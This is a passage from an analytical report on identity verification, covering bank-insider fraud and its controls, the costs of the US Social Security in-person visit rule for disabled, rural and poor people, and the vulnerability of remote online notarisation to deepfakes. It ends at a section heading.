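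Tips exposed 40% of the banking cases, and management review and internal audit together found another 27%. Across all industries, 55% of tips came from employees and 21% from customers. Relying on tips is a particular problem for false visits, because the people who bought accounts from Rodriguez had no reason to complain. A customer whose savings disappear will phone the bank, but someone whose stolen identity was used to open an account may not find out for months.

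Frauds that came to light only when the police notified the organisation had lasted a median of 24 months. The TD cases seem to fit this pattern. Nunez-Flores's scheme ran for more than two and a half years, until his arrest in October 2023, and the schemes of Rodriguez, Ayala and Gerardo Aquino all ended the following month. The timing suggests that one investigation stopped them, and that nothing in their own branches would have. A colleague warned Wilfredo Aquino that Sze's activity "looks like money laundering", but Aquino carried on.

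ACFE's sample can't show how common insider fraud is. Members chose which cases to submit, and ACFE warns that the number of cases from an industry doesn't indicate whether fraud is more common there. Banks may supply the most cases partly because they employ many fraud examiners. The survey also counts all misuse of an employer's resources, so it includes managers who falsify expenses as well as tellers who open mule accounts.

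### Whether branches are worse than remote channels

Nobody has published a rate of insider fraud per visit. Prosecutions cover only employees who were caught, and they don't show how many genuine accounts the same branches opened. Rodriguez sold about 140 accounts in a year, fewer than three a week, but the court papers don't give the number of genuine accounts opened alongside them.

Remote services have corrupt staff too. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange without branches, disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' details, then used the details to pose as Coinbase. The theft affected nearly 70,000 customers, far more than any case of bribed branch staff described here, and Coinbase estimated the cost at between $180 million and $400 million. Support agents can also reset a password or enrol a new phone for a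 caller, which is the remote equivalent of recording a false visit.

Unlike a branch clerk, software that checks selfies can't be bribed. But someone has to review the cases it can't decide, and an organisation that uses visits as a fallback sends those cases to a branch. These are the requests where an impostor has the most to gain, such as account recoveries and large transfers. If a clerk's record overrides every earlier warning, a gang needs only one dishonest clerk to get a fraudulent request approved.

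Recruiting more corrupt clerks is much harder than running more copies of a program. A gang has to find each clerk, pay him and hope that he doesn't report the approach. His login is also recorded on every account he opens, so once investigators look, they can usually list all of those accounts. Remote attackers in another country leave no comparable record.

A gang can also get mule accounts from a branch without a corrupt clerk. Prosecutors say a crew in the Bronx recruited homeless people and walked them into branches to open accounts (Pape, 2026, *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless*). A later section covers hired stand-ins like these.

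On this evidence, branch staff pose a different risk from remote staff, and it is unclear which risk is larger. A visit still keeps out impostors who have no accomplice inside the bank, which is probably most of them, judging by the cost of recruiting one. But a bank shouldn't treat one employee's word as proof that a visit took place, and several controls can remove the need to.

### A second employee

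When a second employee must repeat the check, a gang has to corrupt both. If one employee in 50 would take a bribe (an invented figure) and the second employee were picked at random, the chance that both were dishonest would be one in 2,500.

That figure assumes the two act independently, and colleagues often don't. A corrupt clerk can recruit a friend or ask a busy colleague for a quick signature. In ACFE's cases, frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, against $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. Collusion may cause larger losses because it defeats this control, or larger frauds may need more people.

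The second employee must also be free to refuse. In the Alpharetta case the alleged accomplice was an assistant manager, whom a junior clerk might well ask to approve an unusual account. An employee in another branch, who sees the customer over a video link from a camera the bank controls, would be harder to pressure. These cases are not tests of how well a second check works, so the argument for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

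### Biometrics taken at the counter

Rodriguez needed only photos of documents to open the accounts. If TD's system had refused to open an account without a live fingerprint or face that matched an independent record, as Mexico's rule requires, he would have needed 140 absent people to provide theirs.

A bank that only stores the sample gets less protection, since the clerk could press his own finger to the reader. But a search for duplicates would then find 140 accounts with the same fingerprint. The larger danger comes from exceptions for genuine customers with worn fingerprints, because a clerk who can record that the reader didn't work can sell false entries instead. Exceptions therefore need a second employee more than ordinary visits do.

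Biometrics would also have been of little use against Ayala's unblocked cards, or at Truist, where the account holders were genuine. Evidence on the effect of biometrics on staff fraud in particular is missing. Mexico's facial requirement has been in force for only weeks, and nobody has compared insider fraud there before and after banks began taking fingerprints.

### Cameras and audits

Anyone who checked the branch's camera recordings would have seen that Rodriguez was sitting alone when he recorded his customers' visits. An auditor needs to check only a small share of recordings to catch this kind of fraud. Suppose she picks 5% of new accounts at random, checks the recording for each one, and always notices when the customer is missing. The chance that she misses a clerk after n false visits is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after 14 visits (about five weeks at Rodriguez's pace) and less than one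 in a thousand after all 140. The bank has to keep its recordings long enough for her to check them, and she shouldn't report to the branch manager.

Counting is even easier for accounts and cards. A report of addresses with more than a few accounts would have listed the 86 in Miami, and a count of cards per business would have shown Ayala's. The bank could also bar the employee who serves a customer from removing a block that its fraud team has set.

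ACFE compared frauds at organisations that had each control with frauds at those that didn't.

| Control | Share of cases with it | Median loss, with and without | Median duration, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 and $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
| Active monitoring of data | 49% | $70,000 and $150,000 | 9 and 16 months |
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 and $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
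| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 and $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Hotline for reports | 73% | $100,000 and $150,000 | 12 and 17 months |

These differences are large, but they don't prove that the controls caused them. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, including external audits of financial statements, which are unlikely to catch a teller stealing. Organisations that have one control tend to have others, and are probably better run. The figures also cover every industry, and they leave out frauds that a control prevented altogether.

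ACFE's evidence for surveillance is weaker. Frauds exposed by surveillance or monitoring had a median loss of $66,000 and lasted six months, the shortest of any detection method. But the loss figure is based on only 34 cases, and the category includes more than cameras.

### Random assignment

A bribed clerk is much less useful to an accomplice who can't choose him. If a branch has five clerks, one of them corrupt, and the queue assigns customers at random, the accomplice would face an honest clerk four times, on average, for each time he reached the corrupt one. With the invented one-in-ten chance of arrest from earlier, that is 0.4 arrests per success, or $40,000 in expected cost.

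The accomplice can partly get around the assignment of clerks by leaving when he sees the wrong one. A branch could make this harder by scanning his identity document at the door, before it assigns a clerk, so that it has a record if he repeatedly walks out. The scan also stops a clerk from inventing a visit on his own, because he can open an account only for someone the queue has sent him. Branches with one clerk on duty can do this only by video link.

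No source cited here measures the effect of randomly assigning bank customers to clerks. The closest evidence is ACFE's figure for job rotation and compulsory holidays, which also separate a clerk from regular accomplices. But a manager who can override the queue can still choose his customers, as Wilfredo Aquino in effect did with Sze.

Neither the queue nor the fingerprint reader would have stopped Lam, who only needed to look at a screen. To catch this kind of fraud, a bank has to log every account an employee opens and ask why he opened the accounts of customers who had neither come in nor called.

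## What a required visit costs disabled, rural and poor people

Fingerprint readers, second employees and random queues add a few minutes for a customer who is already at the counter, but some honest customers struggle to get there because of poor health, distance or the bus fare. An impostor can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a branch that suits him.

The defender's formula given earlier includes these costs as v, the price of a visit, and x·H, the harm to genuine people who give up. Banks rarely publish figures for either. Some of the best figures come from the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits to about 70 million people. In March 2025 it announced that anyone who couldn't prove their identity online would have to come to an office, then scaled back the requirement over the following months.

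### Social Security's rule and its revisions

In early 2025, people could still phone the Social Security Administration to claim a benefit or change the bank account that received it. Staff checked who they were by asking for personal details. On 18 March 2025 the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, said this would stop within two weeks. According to AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, he said the agency was losing more than $100 million a year to direct-deposit fraud, in which a thief redirects somebody's benefit to his own account. Dudek blamed stolen data rather than AI. Criminals could buy the answers to the agency's questions, so he thought the questions no longer proved who was calling.

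| Date | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | Announced that claims and bank-account changes would need an online account or a visit |
| 26 March | Exempted claims for disability insurance, Medicare (health insurance) and Supplemental Security Income (for people with little money) |
| 8 April | Dropped the rule for most other claims |
| 14 April | Stopped changing bank accounts by phone |
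| 28 April | Resumed this for callers with a one-time code from an online account |
| 18 July | Proposed asking for the code in four more phone services |
| 31 July | Withdrew that proposal |
| March 2026 | Confirmed that only bank-account changes need the stronger check |

The March exemptions made sense. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) explains that staff have several later chances to notice an impostor while they decide a disability claim. But a thief redirecting an existing benefit has to get through only one conversation before the next payment goes to him.

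The one-time code spares some callers the trip. When a caller asks to change her bank details, an employee phones her back, and she signs in to her online account, generates an eight-digit code that lasts three hours and reads it out. To open the online account, she has to photograph her identity document and take a selfie, the kind of check that impostors attack with deepfakes. If she has no online account and can't open one, she must ask her bank to send the new details or go to an office.

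The July proposal covered changing an address, asking about a claim, and getting a tax statement or a letter confirming a benefit. The agency expected the proposal to send 3.4 million people to its offices, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud*. It had given little evidence that thieves were interested in any of these services. When it backed down, it also said the code was now optional for bank-account changes, but its instructions to staff still required the code, as reported in Government Executive's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025).

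The repeated changes also did harm. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the rule, told the agency that worried people had gone to offices to prove their identity when they didn't need to. It also said that fraudsters had used the rule, which was meant to stop impersonation, as a pretext to email people while posing as the agency and ask them to "verify" themselves.

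By late 2026 the rule covered much less than Dudek had announced. In August AARP was still telling readers that they couldn't change their bank details by phone without an online account. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports 105 million online accounts, up from about 70 million in spring 2025, though many belong to workers who don't yet receive a benefit.

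### How many people would travel, and how far

The agency estimated internally that the original plan would send up to 85,000 extra people a week to its offices, or about 4.4 million a year, according to Axios' *As Social Security services are cut back*. After the agency kept phone claims and added the code, its estimate fell to about 1.93 million extra visits a year.

In 2026 the Social Security Administration raised this estimate to about 2.1 million. It expected only 530,000 callers a year, about one in five, to get through with the code, and another 26,000 to try and fail. Its reply to critics, the *Addendum to the Supporting Statement For my Social Security*, said the 2.1 million would visit an office. But the official notice published at about the same time described the same group as people using "an alternate method", which could include asking their bank, so the figure is better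 read as an upper limit on office visits.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel* estimates that half of Americans over 65 live at least a 33-minute round-trip drive from their nearest Social Security office, assuming no traffic. For 13.5 million people over 65, nearly a quarter of that age group, the round trip takes more than an hour. The think tank puts the extra driving at more than a million hours a year. More than 6 million people over 65 don't drive, and nearly 8 million have a condition that makes it difficult to leave home.

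Some people must travel much farther than these averages. In North Dakota, 13,000 older people live more than a 180-mile round trip from an office. Alaska has three offices, and some communities have no road to any of them. The agency acknowledged in Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) that 15,000 Alaskans need a replacement Social Security card each year and often travel a long way at high cost to get one.

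People who depend on the phone are also more likely than others to find the alternatives difficult. CCD (2025), a coalition of disability organisations, told the agency that in its experience people phone because they don't have internet access or aren't comfortable using the internet. Making callers choose between a website and an in-person visit therefore mainly affects people who had already ruled out the website.

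### Would a visit have paid for itself on phone claims?

A visit takes an older person about 77 minutes, worth $30.12, not counting fuel, a taxi or the clerk's wages. The Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) allows 23 minutes for waiting and nine for making the change, and values an hour of a person's time at $23.47. The think tank estimates that an older person's average round trip adds 45 minutes.

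The agency valued the time of the 2.1 million people who don't use the code at $26 million a year, but did not count their travel. If all of them made the average trip, their travel time would be worth another $37 million.

In April 2025 the agency began using software to pick out suspicious phone claims and send those claimants to an office. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* describes an internal document reporting that, out of more than 110,000 claims, the agency found two that were probably fraudulent (DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting office). At that rate, requiring a $30 visit from every claimant pays for itself only if each fraud would have cost at least $1.65 million. A thief collecting $2,000 a month, roughly the average retirement benefit, would need 69 years to take that much.

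This calculation could be wrong in several ways. The software may have missed frauds, particularly the convincing ones, and nobody confirmed the two it found. News of the check may have deterred thieves. A visit could also stop things that the software doesn't look for. Still, f would have to be hundreds of times higher to change the conclusion.

Using software to choose who visits gives a much better result and is roughly how a fallback should work. The software flagged fewer than 1% of the claims, so at most 1,100 people would have had to come in. At $30 each, their visits would have cost $33,000, or $16,500 for each likely fraud. A false pension would cost the agency that much in a little over eight months. The agency undid some of the benefit by holding every phone claim for three days while the software ran, which slowed retirement claims by 25%. It dropped the hold in May.

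### Would it pay on bank-account changes?

The case for visits is stronger here because the Social Security Administration has a documented problem with direct-deposit fraud. If visits stopped all $100 million of it and 2 million people came in, each visit would save $50, which is more than $30. But replacing a phone call with a visit can't stop a thief who uses the website. In *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025), the agency said about 40% of this fraud involves a phone call. Visits would therefore save at most about $40 million, or $20 each.

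(A DOGE engineer turned this figure round on television, saying that 40% of the calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. If that were true, a visit would be worth almost any trouble.)

Nobody has explained where the $100 million figure came from, and it is hard to reconcile with the agency's other numbers. In March 2024 its anti-fraud officials estimated that thieves had redirected about 2,000 people's payments in the previous year. If both figures were right, victims lost an average of $50,000 each, or around two years of benefits.

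Auditors found much smaller losses. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025) estimates that unauthorised changes made through the national phone line diverted $2.2 million from about 1,197 people in the last three months of 2023. That is about $1,840 each, close to one monthly payment, so victims or the agency seem to have noticed quickly. Staff on the same line changed bank details for 74,916 people in October 2024. If the monthly volume was similar in late 2023, about one change in 190 was fraudulent, and requiring a visit would have saved about $10 per caller if it had stopped all the fraud.

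| Fraud that visits are assumed to stop | Saving per visit | Does it cover a $30 visit? |
|---|---|---|
| All $100 million of direct-deposit fraud | $50 | Yes |
| The 40% that involves a phone call | $20 | No |
| What auditors found on the national phone line | $10 | No |

The $10 estimate is probably too low. The audit and the count of callers come from different years, and the agency says this kind of fraud rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. The auditors also looked only at the national line, not calls to local offices, and they started with people who had reported a missing payment. Phone fraud would have had to triple between the two autumns for the visits to save as much as they cost, which is possible. The saving per visit would also double if half of the 2 million people asked their bank to send the details instead, because there would be half as many visits.

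The auditors also listened to recorded calls from October 2024 and estimated that staff hadn't properly verified 25,638 callers, about a third, before changing their bank details. The old system was therefore weak partly because staff skipped the questions, and the agency could have fixed that without asking pensioners to travel. But better-trained staff would still accept a thief who had bought the right answers.

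The agency says direct-deposit fraud is now at an all-time low. It credits all its measures together, including controls on other channels, and it did no cost-benefit analysis of the code, so no one can tell how much of the fall came from making people visit.

### Honest people who look like fraudsters

None of these sums includes the harm to people who give up. People often change their bank details at a bad time. A widow may need her first account of her own because her husband handled the money, or a man in failing health may have moved near his daughter. Others are fraud victims who had to close a compromised account. If one honest caller in a hundred gave up and missed a single payment of $1,840, that would add $18 to the cost of each visit and bring the total to $48, nearly all of the $50 in the most favourable estimate. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented for illustration.

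The agency's best early evidence that its checks work may include some of these people. Between 29 March and 26 April 2025, it flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers after someone asked for a change by phone and failed a security measure. Up to 72% never tried again, which a spokesperson called "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate", according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*. The agency claimed its tools had saved $19.9 million.

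That 72% is about 14,400 people in four weeks. In late 2023, when the checks were weaker, thieves succeeded on the national line about 400 times a month. Fraud had risen since then and most attempts presumably fail, so many of the 14,400 may well have been criminals. But an old man who hangs up because he doesn't understand what the agent wants is recorded the same way. If an institution counts abandoned requests as prevented fraud, its checks will look more effective when they drive away more honest people.

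### What happens when offices get harder to use

The strongest evidence on who gives up comes from an earlier period, when the agency was closing offices. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied 118 closures. They compared places that lost their nearest office with places that lost theirs several years later, before and after each closure. They presented evidence that the timing was effectively random, so differences between the two groups should reflect the closures.

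Applications for disability benefits fell by 10% in the surrounding areas, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. The effect lasted at least two years. The average postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every quarter, so most of the missing applicants would probably have qualified. The inconvenience mostly put off people who needed help, particularly those with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by economists, that a little inconvenience is useful because it puts off people who don't need help.

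Deshpande and Li also found that a closure added about 10 minutes to the drive and 37 minutes to the journey by public transport, and raised walk-in waits at neighbouring offices by 36%. They attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at those offices, 42% to other burdens of switching offices and only 4% to the longer drive.

Distance is likely to matter more under a rule that requires a visit than it did in the study, where people who lived far away could apply by phone instead. The study's result on crowding is more worrying for such a rule, because sending 2 million more people to the same offices would also lengthen the queue for everyone who was already coming. Even offices that stay open could then lose some of their most deserving applicants.

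Deshpande and Li estimate that the 118 closures cost society 5.4 times their benefit, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. That ratio assumes the government's current standard for who counts as disabled is right. If only the most severely disabled people deserve help, the closures are a net gain.

So far the agency's figures don't show the crowding that its critics predicted. The average office wait was 23 minutes in February 2026, and the average for fiscal 2025 was nearly 30% below the year before. An internal plan set a target of no more than 15 million visits in fiscal 2026, down from over 31 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025). The agency was telling callers without an online account to come in while trying to halve office visits. Critics took the target as a sign of closures to come, according to the Associated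 Press' *The Social Security Administration plans to cut field office visits by 50%* (2025), although the agency says it has not permanently closed any field office since January 2025.

The consumer group Which? has counted more than 6,000 branch closures by British banks and building societies since 2015. Each closure makes a visit harder for people nearby, so a rule requiring visits that was reasonable when a bank wrote it can become harsh even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

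### Blind people at the counter and on the phone

Some people still face difficulty once they reach the office. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 people who are blind or have low vision, 11 of them totally blind, and analysed 219 Reddit posts about proving identity to government agencies. One woman they interviewed described checking in at a Social Security office on a kiosk with no Braille or raised buttons. She has to bring a friend to read the screen to her. "I have to say my social security out loud", she said, in a room full of strangers. The kiosk has an option for blind users, but she said choosing it changes nothing.

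One participant reveals her Social Security number to a friend and anyone sitting nearby during a visit meant to protect her identity. Another takes his passport and medical records to appointments on public transport and worries about losing them. Others had to let staff or volunteers fill in their forms and see their details.

Remote checks shut out some of the same people. Photographing an identity card means lining up edges that a blind person can't see. One participant failed at every attempt and lost access to her benefit letters. Another holds the camera at elbow height to steady it, then has software read the picture back to check that he photographed the right side of the card. Others asked for a one-time password, left the page to find it in their email, and returned to find that the page had expired and sent them a new password.

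Stronger defences against deepfakes are likely to make this worse, because a liveness check that requires a particular pose or position relies on the user being able to see the screen. Several participants found the phone the easiest channel, but it is also the one most directly exposed to voice cloning. Three-quarters of the participants raised worries about AI.

The study had 16 volunteers, so it can show how these checks fail but not how often. The Reddit posts came from general forums about benefits and disability, so many of the writers may be able to see. One writer described driving 45 minutes each way to an office 12 times in five months without managing to change a bank account.

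Many older people can't use the online route simply because they lack broadband or a smartphone. About three in ten Americans over 65 have no broadband at home, and about four in ten had no smartphone when the think tank collected its figures. But people who go in person need an unexpired driving licence, state identity card or passport, and 13% of people aged 70 or over have no driving licence.

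Visitors who arrive without a document can sign in to their online account at the counter and generate the same one-time code that callers use. This is odd, because the agency sends people to its offices when they can't pass a remote check, then accepts that check in place of an ID card. An impostor who had used a deepfake to open an account in someone's name could also use the code to get past a clerk. The risk is small, since the agency expects only 395 people a year to use this option.

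### People who can't come at all

Some people can't visit at all. Critics of the rule cited nursing-home residents and people the agency has banned from its buildings.

Banks have handled such customers badly. In June 2020, in the Indian state of Odisha, a woman dragged her mother, who was about 100, to a bank on a cot. She said the manager wouldn't release ₹1,500 of government relief money without seeing the account holder. Officials said he had offered to come to the house the next day, and the bank suspended him. In April 2023, in the same state, somebody filmed a woman of about 70 walking barefoot to a State Bank of India branch to collect her pension, leaning on a broken chair. According to the bank, the local payment agent could no longer match her damaged fingers to her stored prints, so the branch visit was the fallback.

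Both women were collecting small, regular payments from the state. Such payments put little money at risk and often go to people who are old and ill. Under the defender's formula, these payments should be among the last transactions to require a visit.

### Exceptions and home visits

The American rule has an exception for "dire need". If a caller can neither get a code nor visit, an employee interviews them by phone and fills in a form, and a manager decides. Approved callers then answer the old security questions. The agency expects to grant about 89,000 exceptions a year, or 3% of the people who ask to change their bank details. Around 14% of older Americans say they have a condition that makes it hard to leave home. Some of them will use the code or ask their bank, but the gap between 3% and 14% suggests that many people who find a visit very difficult won't qualify.

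Making exceptions easier to get would also help thieves. Anyone can claim over the phone to be bedridden, and the agency admits that the questions are weak. The manager's approval makes it harder for one corrupt employee to sell exceptions, though the manager sees only what the employee wrote. It would help if the agency called back on a number already on file and wrote to the customer's address before moving the money.

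Sending an official to the customer's home gives better evidence. If a visit cost $100 (an invented figure), visiting all 89,000 people would cost $8.9 million a year, which is plausible for an agency that says it was losing $100 million. Visiting 2.1 million would cost $210 million, so home visits work only for people who can't travel. The official also works unobserved, like the Indian bank officers, so should carry a fingerprint reader or camera that the institution controls.

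Home visits also put customers at risk, because a frail person who expects an official at the door is an easy target for a fraudster posing as one. The institution could send a letter with the visitor's name and a code word, and the customer could ask for the word before she lets him in.

### Counters nearer home

Letting people prove their identity at other institutions can shorten the trip. In the US, people who can't verify themselves online for Login.gov, one of the two sign-in services that Social Security uses, can take their documents to a participating post office. There are far more post offices than Social Security offices, and one trip sets up an account that will produce codes for years. But applicants start the process online, so the post office helps someone whose selfie check failed more than someone with no internet.

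British banks share "banking hubs", where Post Office staff handle cash and each bank sends an employee one day a week. That may be enough for opening an account, but a customer who loses her phone on a Tuesday would have to wait six days if her bank comes on Mondays. For urgent cases, a hub would need a video link to her own bank.

NIST accepts a kiosk with a remote agent on its screen even at its highest level, and such a kiosk could also stand in a library or town hall. It could bring a strong check to a small town for much less than a branch costs, but only if blind people and wheelchair users can operate it. An "accessible" button doesn't guarantee that they can, as the Social Security kiosks show.

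Mobile teams can serve places that can't support a counter, and the agency has sent some to remote parts of Alaska. A team that comes every few months can't help a person whose payment is due on Friday, but it can check her documents in advance and register a security key and a spare, so that she can later approve changes from home. In remote places, enrolling people this way is probably a better use of an infrequent visit than checking individual transactions.

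### Helpers and representatives

Under NIST's guidelines, several kinds of people can help an applicant who can't pass the normal checks. A trusted referee is a trained agent of the provider who can make risk-based judgments, for instance when someone's documents are out of date. An applicant reference vouches for the applicant's circumstances. A process assistant, such as an interpreter or someone who reads a screen aloud, gives practical help but has no part in the decision.

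If the office employed a process assistant, the blind visitor at the kiosk wouldn't have to share her number with a friend, though she would still need somewhere private to say it. The referee's role is harder to design because referees need the freedom to accept unusual evidence, and a fraudster with a sad story will look for whoever has that freedom. Referees should therefore have no say in which cases they get, and auditors should check a larger share of their decisions than of ordinary ones.

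Social Security also lets a "representative payee" manage a benefit for someone who can't. An individual payee, such as a daughter, has to prove her own identity before she changes the bank account. Organisations such as nursing homes don't have to use the code and can still change details as before. That spares residents the journey, but an employee of the home could redirect their payments, and the residents are unlikely to notice. Requiring a second signature from the home and notifying a relative would help guard against this at little cost.

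Relying on relatives is also risky. Oommen and Sharma argue that people who can't use a secure channel alone give their passwords to someone who can. A formal representative is safer than a grandson who signs in as his grandmother, because the representative has limited powers and the institution records the representative's actions under their own name.

### Letting people choose their own check

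Some remedies require no travel. A beneficiary can ask her bank to send her new account details to Social Security, though not all banks offer this service. The agency then relies on the bank having checked her identity properly. A gang that opened an account in a pensioner's name with a doctored selfie could ask that bank to redirect her pension, so this route is only as secure as the participating bank with the weakest identity checks.

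A waiting period can also substitute for a visit. Social Security used to hold changes to a person's bank details for 30 days. Axios' *DOGE Social Security plan targets small fraud at possible high cost* (2025) reports that Dudek ended the hold in March 2025 to improve service, in the same package that required visits. An employee told Axios that the hold was meant to limit internet fraud. A month's delay gives the real owner time to read a letter and object, and it does no harm to an honest person if her old account still works. If she has closed it, or a thief controls it, the delay could leave her without money for rent.

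The agency could make a change take effect after a delay and a letter, and let anyone who needs it sooner visit an office, use a code or ask for a home visit. Most people would never travel. A thief would have to intercept the letter or risk coming to the counter, which few would do for a single payment of $1,840.

People could also choose stricter protection in advance, as savers do with the locks in Singapore and Hong Kong. Social Security already offers a block that stops anyone, including the beneficiary, from changing the beneficiary's bank details online or through a bank until the beneficiary contacts a local office. The block suits a healthy person who lives near an office and distrusts computers, but it would be a poor choice for someone in rural Alaska. The main limit of optional protection is that few people change default settings, so the agency's default requirements will still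 determine how most people fare. For small regular payments, a bedridden person with an ordinary telephone should be able to meet those requirements.

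## Remote notarisation laws

A thief who impersonates a landowner and sells an empty plot takes its whole value at once, whereas pension fraud yields small monthly payments. In the United States, the main identity check on such a sale is often a notary, a state-commissioned witness to signatures. The notary checks the signer's identity, confirms that they are signing willingly, and adds a certificate and seal. Lenders, courts and land offices then rely on the document without meeting the signer.

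Most American notaries aren't lawyers, and they confirm only that the signer is the person named, not that he owns the land. There are about 4.4 million of them, according to the National Notary Association's 2024 paper *Digitally Disguised*.

Traditionally, the signer must appear before the notary in person. The Virginia General Assembly's *H 163* (2026), which rewrote much of the state's notary law, still defines an acknowledgment, the notarial act usually used for deeds, as one in which the signer "appears in person before the notary". It also allows remote online notarisation, in which the notary watches the signer over live video.

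### How thieves sell land they don't own

In seller impersonation, a thief poses as the owner of a property and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer. The Alabama Securities Commission's *The Alabama Property Protection Act* (2026) describes a common version in which the thief contacts an estate agent through a website and asks her to list an undeveloped plot. The two never meet, the sale goes through electronically, and the real owner may not find out for a long time.

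Jones, Raymond and colleagues (2025) examined deed fraud for Virginia's legislature in *Deed Fraud Study Final Report*. Thieves search public land records for empty property with no mortgage, because a mortgage lender would ask questions. In a 2025 survey of estate agents' associations, vacant land accounted for 62% of reported title fraud and owner-occupied homes for 12%.

In most sales, nobody checks the seller's identity until the parties sign at closing, and the notary may be the only person who checks it. Virginia's court clerks, who file the deeds, had to record any document that looked complete, even if they suspected forgery, so a thief might have to fool only the notary.

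### A remote session, step by step

The signer usually begins with a quiz about his own life, with questions such as which of five addresses he has never lived at. Virginia requires at least five questions with at least five possible answers each. He has two minutes and must get 80% right. If he fails, he can take two more quizzes within 48 hours.

A thief who guessed at random would pass a five-question quiz about 0.7% of the time, or 2% if he used all three attempts. If he knew three of the answers and guessed the other two, he would pass 36% of the time, or 74% with three attempts. The questions come largely from credit records and public data, which criminals have stolen and sold for years. Jones and colleagues cite a journalist who found the answers to his own quiz on Google. The National Notary Association points out that in a family dispute, a spouse or sibling could sit off camera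 and supply the answers.

Next the signer photographs the front and back of his driving licence or passport, and an outside company analyses the pictures to judge whether the document is genuine. AI can help the thief forge these images, and the notary never handles the document itself. Many services also run a liveness check on a selfie, so the thief may need a fake face before he meets the notary.

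On the live video call that follows, the notary compares the signer with his ID and checks that he understands what he is signing. An impostor can use a live face swap or an injection attack, which usually relies on software that mimics an ordinary webcam. The person on camera could also be someone other than the person who took the quiz. Michigan legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require notaries to confirm identity both before and during the call.

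A thief doesn't always need a deepfake, because a forged licence with his own photo will match his face on screen, as it would at a counter. A deepfake helps when, for example, he has a stolen genuine licence or doesn't want his own face recorded.

Many states let a notary identify a remote signer without a quiz or document analysis if she knows the signer personally or if a witness she knows vouches for them. This is a good check in person, but on video an impostor could use a copied face and voice to fool a notary who knows the real person. The National Notary Association considers these methods among the most vulnerable to deepfakes and suggests that states stop accepting personal knowledge in remote sessions.

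After the signing, the notary attaches an electronic seal backed by a cryptographic certificate, which makes any later change to the file detectable. The notary or the service also keeps a recording. These steps protect the document and help investigators, but if an impostor has passed the earlier checks, the seal will protect a false deed.

### The attempts that people have caught

In mid-2024 the National Notary Association knew of no deepfake attempt in a real remote notarisation. That September, a fraudster in Hallandale Beach, Florida, used a deepfake on a notarisation call, according to Jones and colleagues.

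In April 2026 somebody used AI to impersonate the owner of a vacant lot in Maryland during a live video notarisation, in an attempted fraud worth about $100,000. Proof, which ran the session, said it had stopped the fraud, according to HousingWire's *An endless battle*. Proof's software examines the video as well as the signer's device, location and email address. The supposed seller claimed to be local but was operating from elsewhere.

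Brian Maughan, an executive at the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, described another to Inman (2026), a property news service. Title insurers compensate buyers and lenders if a sale turns out to be invalid. Two sellers on a video call knew the property well, and their identity documents had passed the automated checks. When one of them stood up, the picture distorted. An employee then asked both to take off their glasses and put their hands in front of their faces, and the images kept breaking up. Inman says the account is a composite of several similar cases.

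Both accounts come from companies that benefit when people worry about this fraud, and both describe failed attempts. A successful deepfake would look like an ordinary sale until the owner found out. The tests with hands and glasses also rely on flaws in current software, which later versions may fix. A Proof employee told HousingWire that he had set up a live face swap in 15 minutes with commercial software.

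### How many states allow it

Sources give different counts of the states that let notaries work remotely. NotaryLive, which sells remote online notarisation (RON), gives the highest count in *RON Stats 2026* (2026), citing the National Notary Association for 49 states and Washington, DC. *Digital Closings*, by the title insurers' trade association ALTA, and *Remote Electronic Notarization*, by NASS, the association of state secretaries of state, give lower counts. Motto's (2026) article for Proof, *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?*, gives 49 states at the top of the page and 42 further down.

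| Source | States | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NotaryLive | 49 | Permanent laws |
| ALTA | 48 | Laws or executive orders |
| NASS | 47 | Laws that allow it |
| Motto | 42 | Laws in effect in late 2025 |

Part of the difference is timing, since a state can pass a law years before it takes effect. California passed its law in 2023 but has until January 2030 to build the technology. The sources probably also define remote notarisation differently. Motto lists Alabama among the states with no law, yet in 2026 Alabama amended its notary rules to forbid remote notarisation of some deeds, which suggests it had allowed some remote notarisation before. North Carolina still relies on emergency video rules from the pandemic. According to the National Notary Association's *New Notary Laws*, the state has extended them until July 2027, or until it approves its first permanent system.

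The number of states with remote notarisation laws matters less than it seems because a notary follows the law of the state that commissioned her, wherever the signer is. In Motto's example, a Virginia notary can serve a signer in Mississippi, which has no remote law, and Mississippi can accept the notarised document. Proof's on-demand notaries hold commissions from Florida, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia, so those five states' rules govern sessions for signers across the country.

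Motto's own account includes exceptions to his claim that remotely notarised documents are valid in every state. Connecticut forbids remote notarisation for local property closings, even by a notary from another state. Georgia and South Carolina require a lawyer to oversee closings, which limits remote notarisation in practice, and some lenders have their own policies.

### The SECURE Notarization Act

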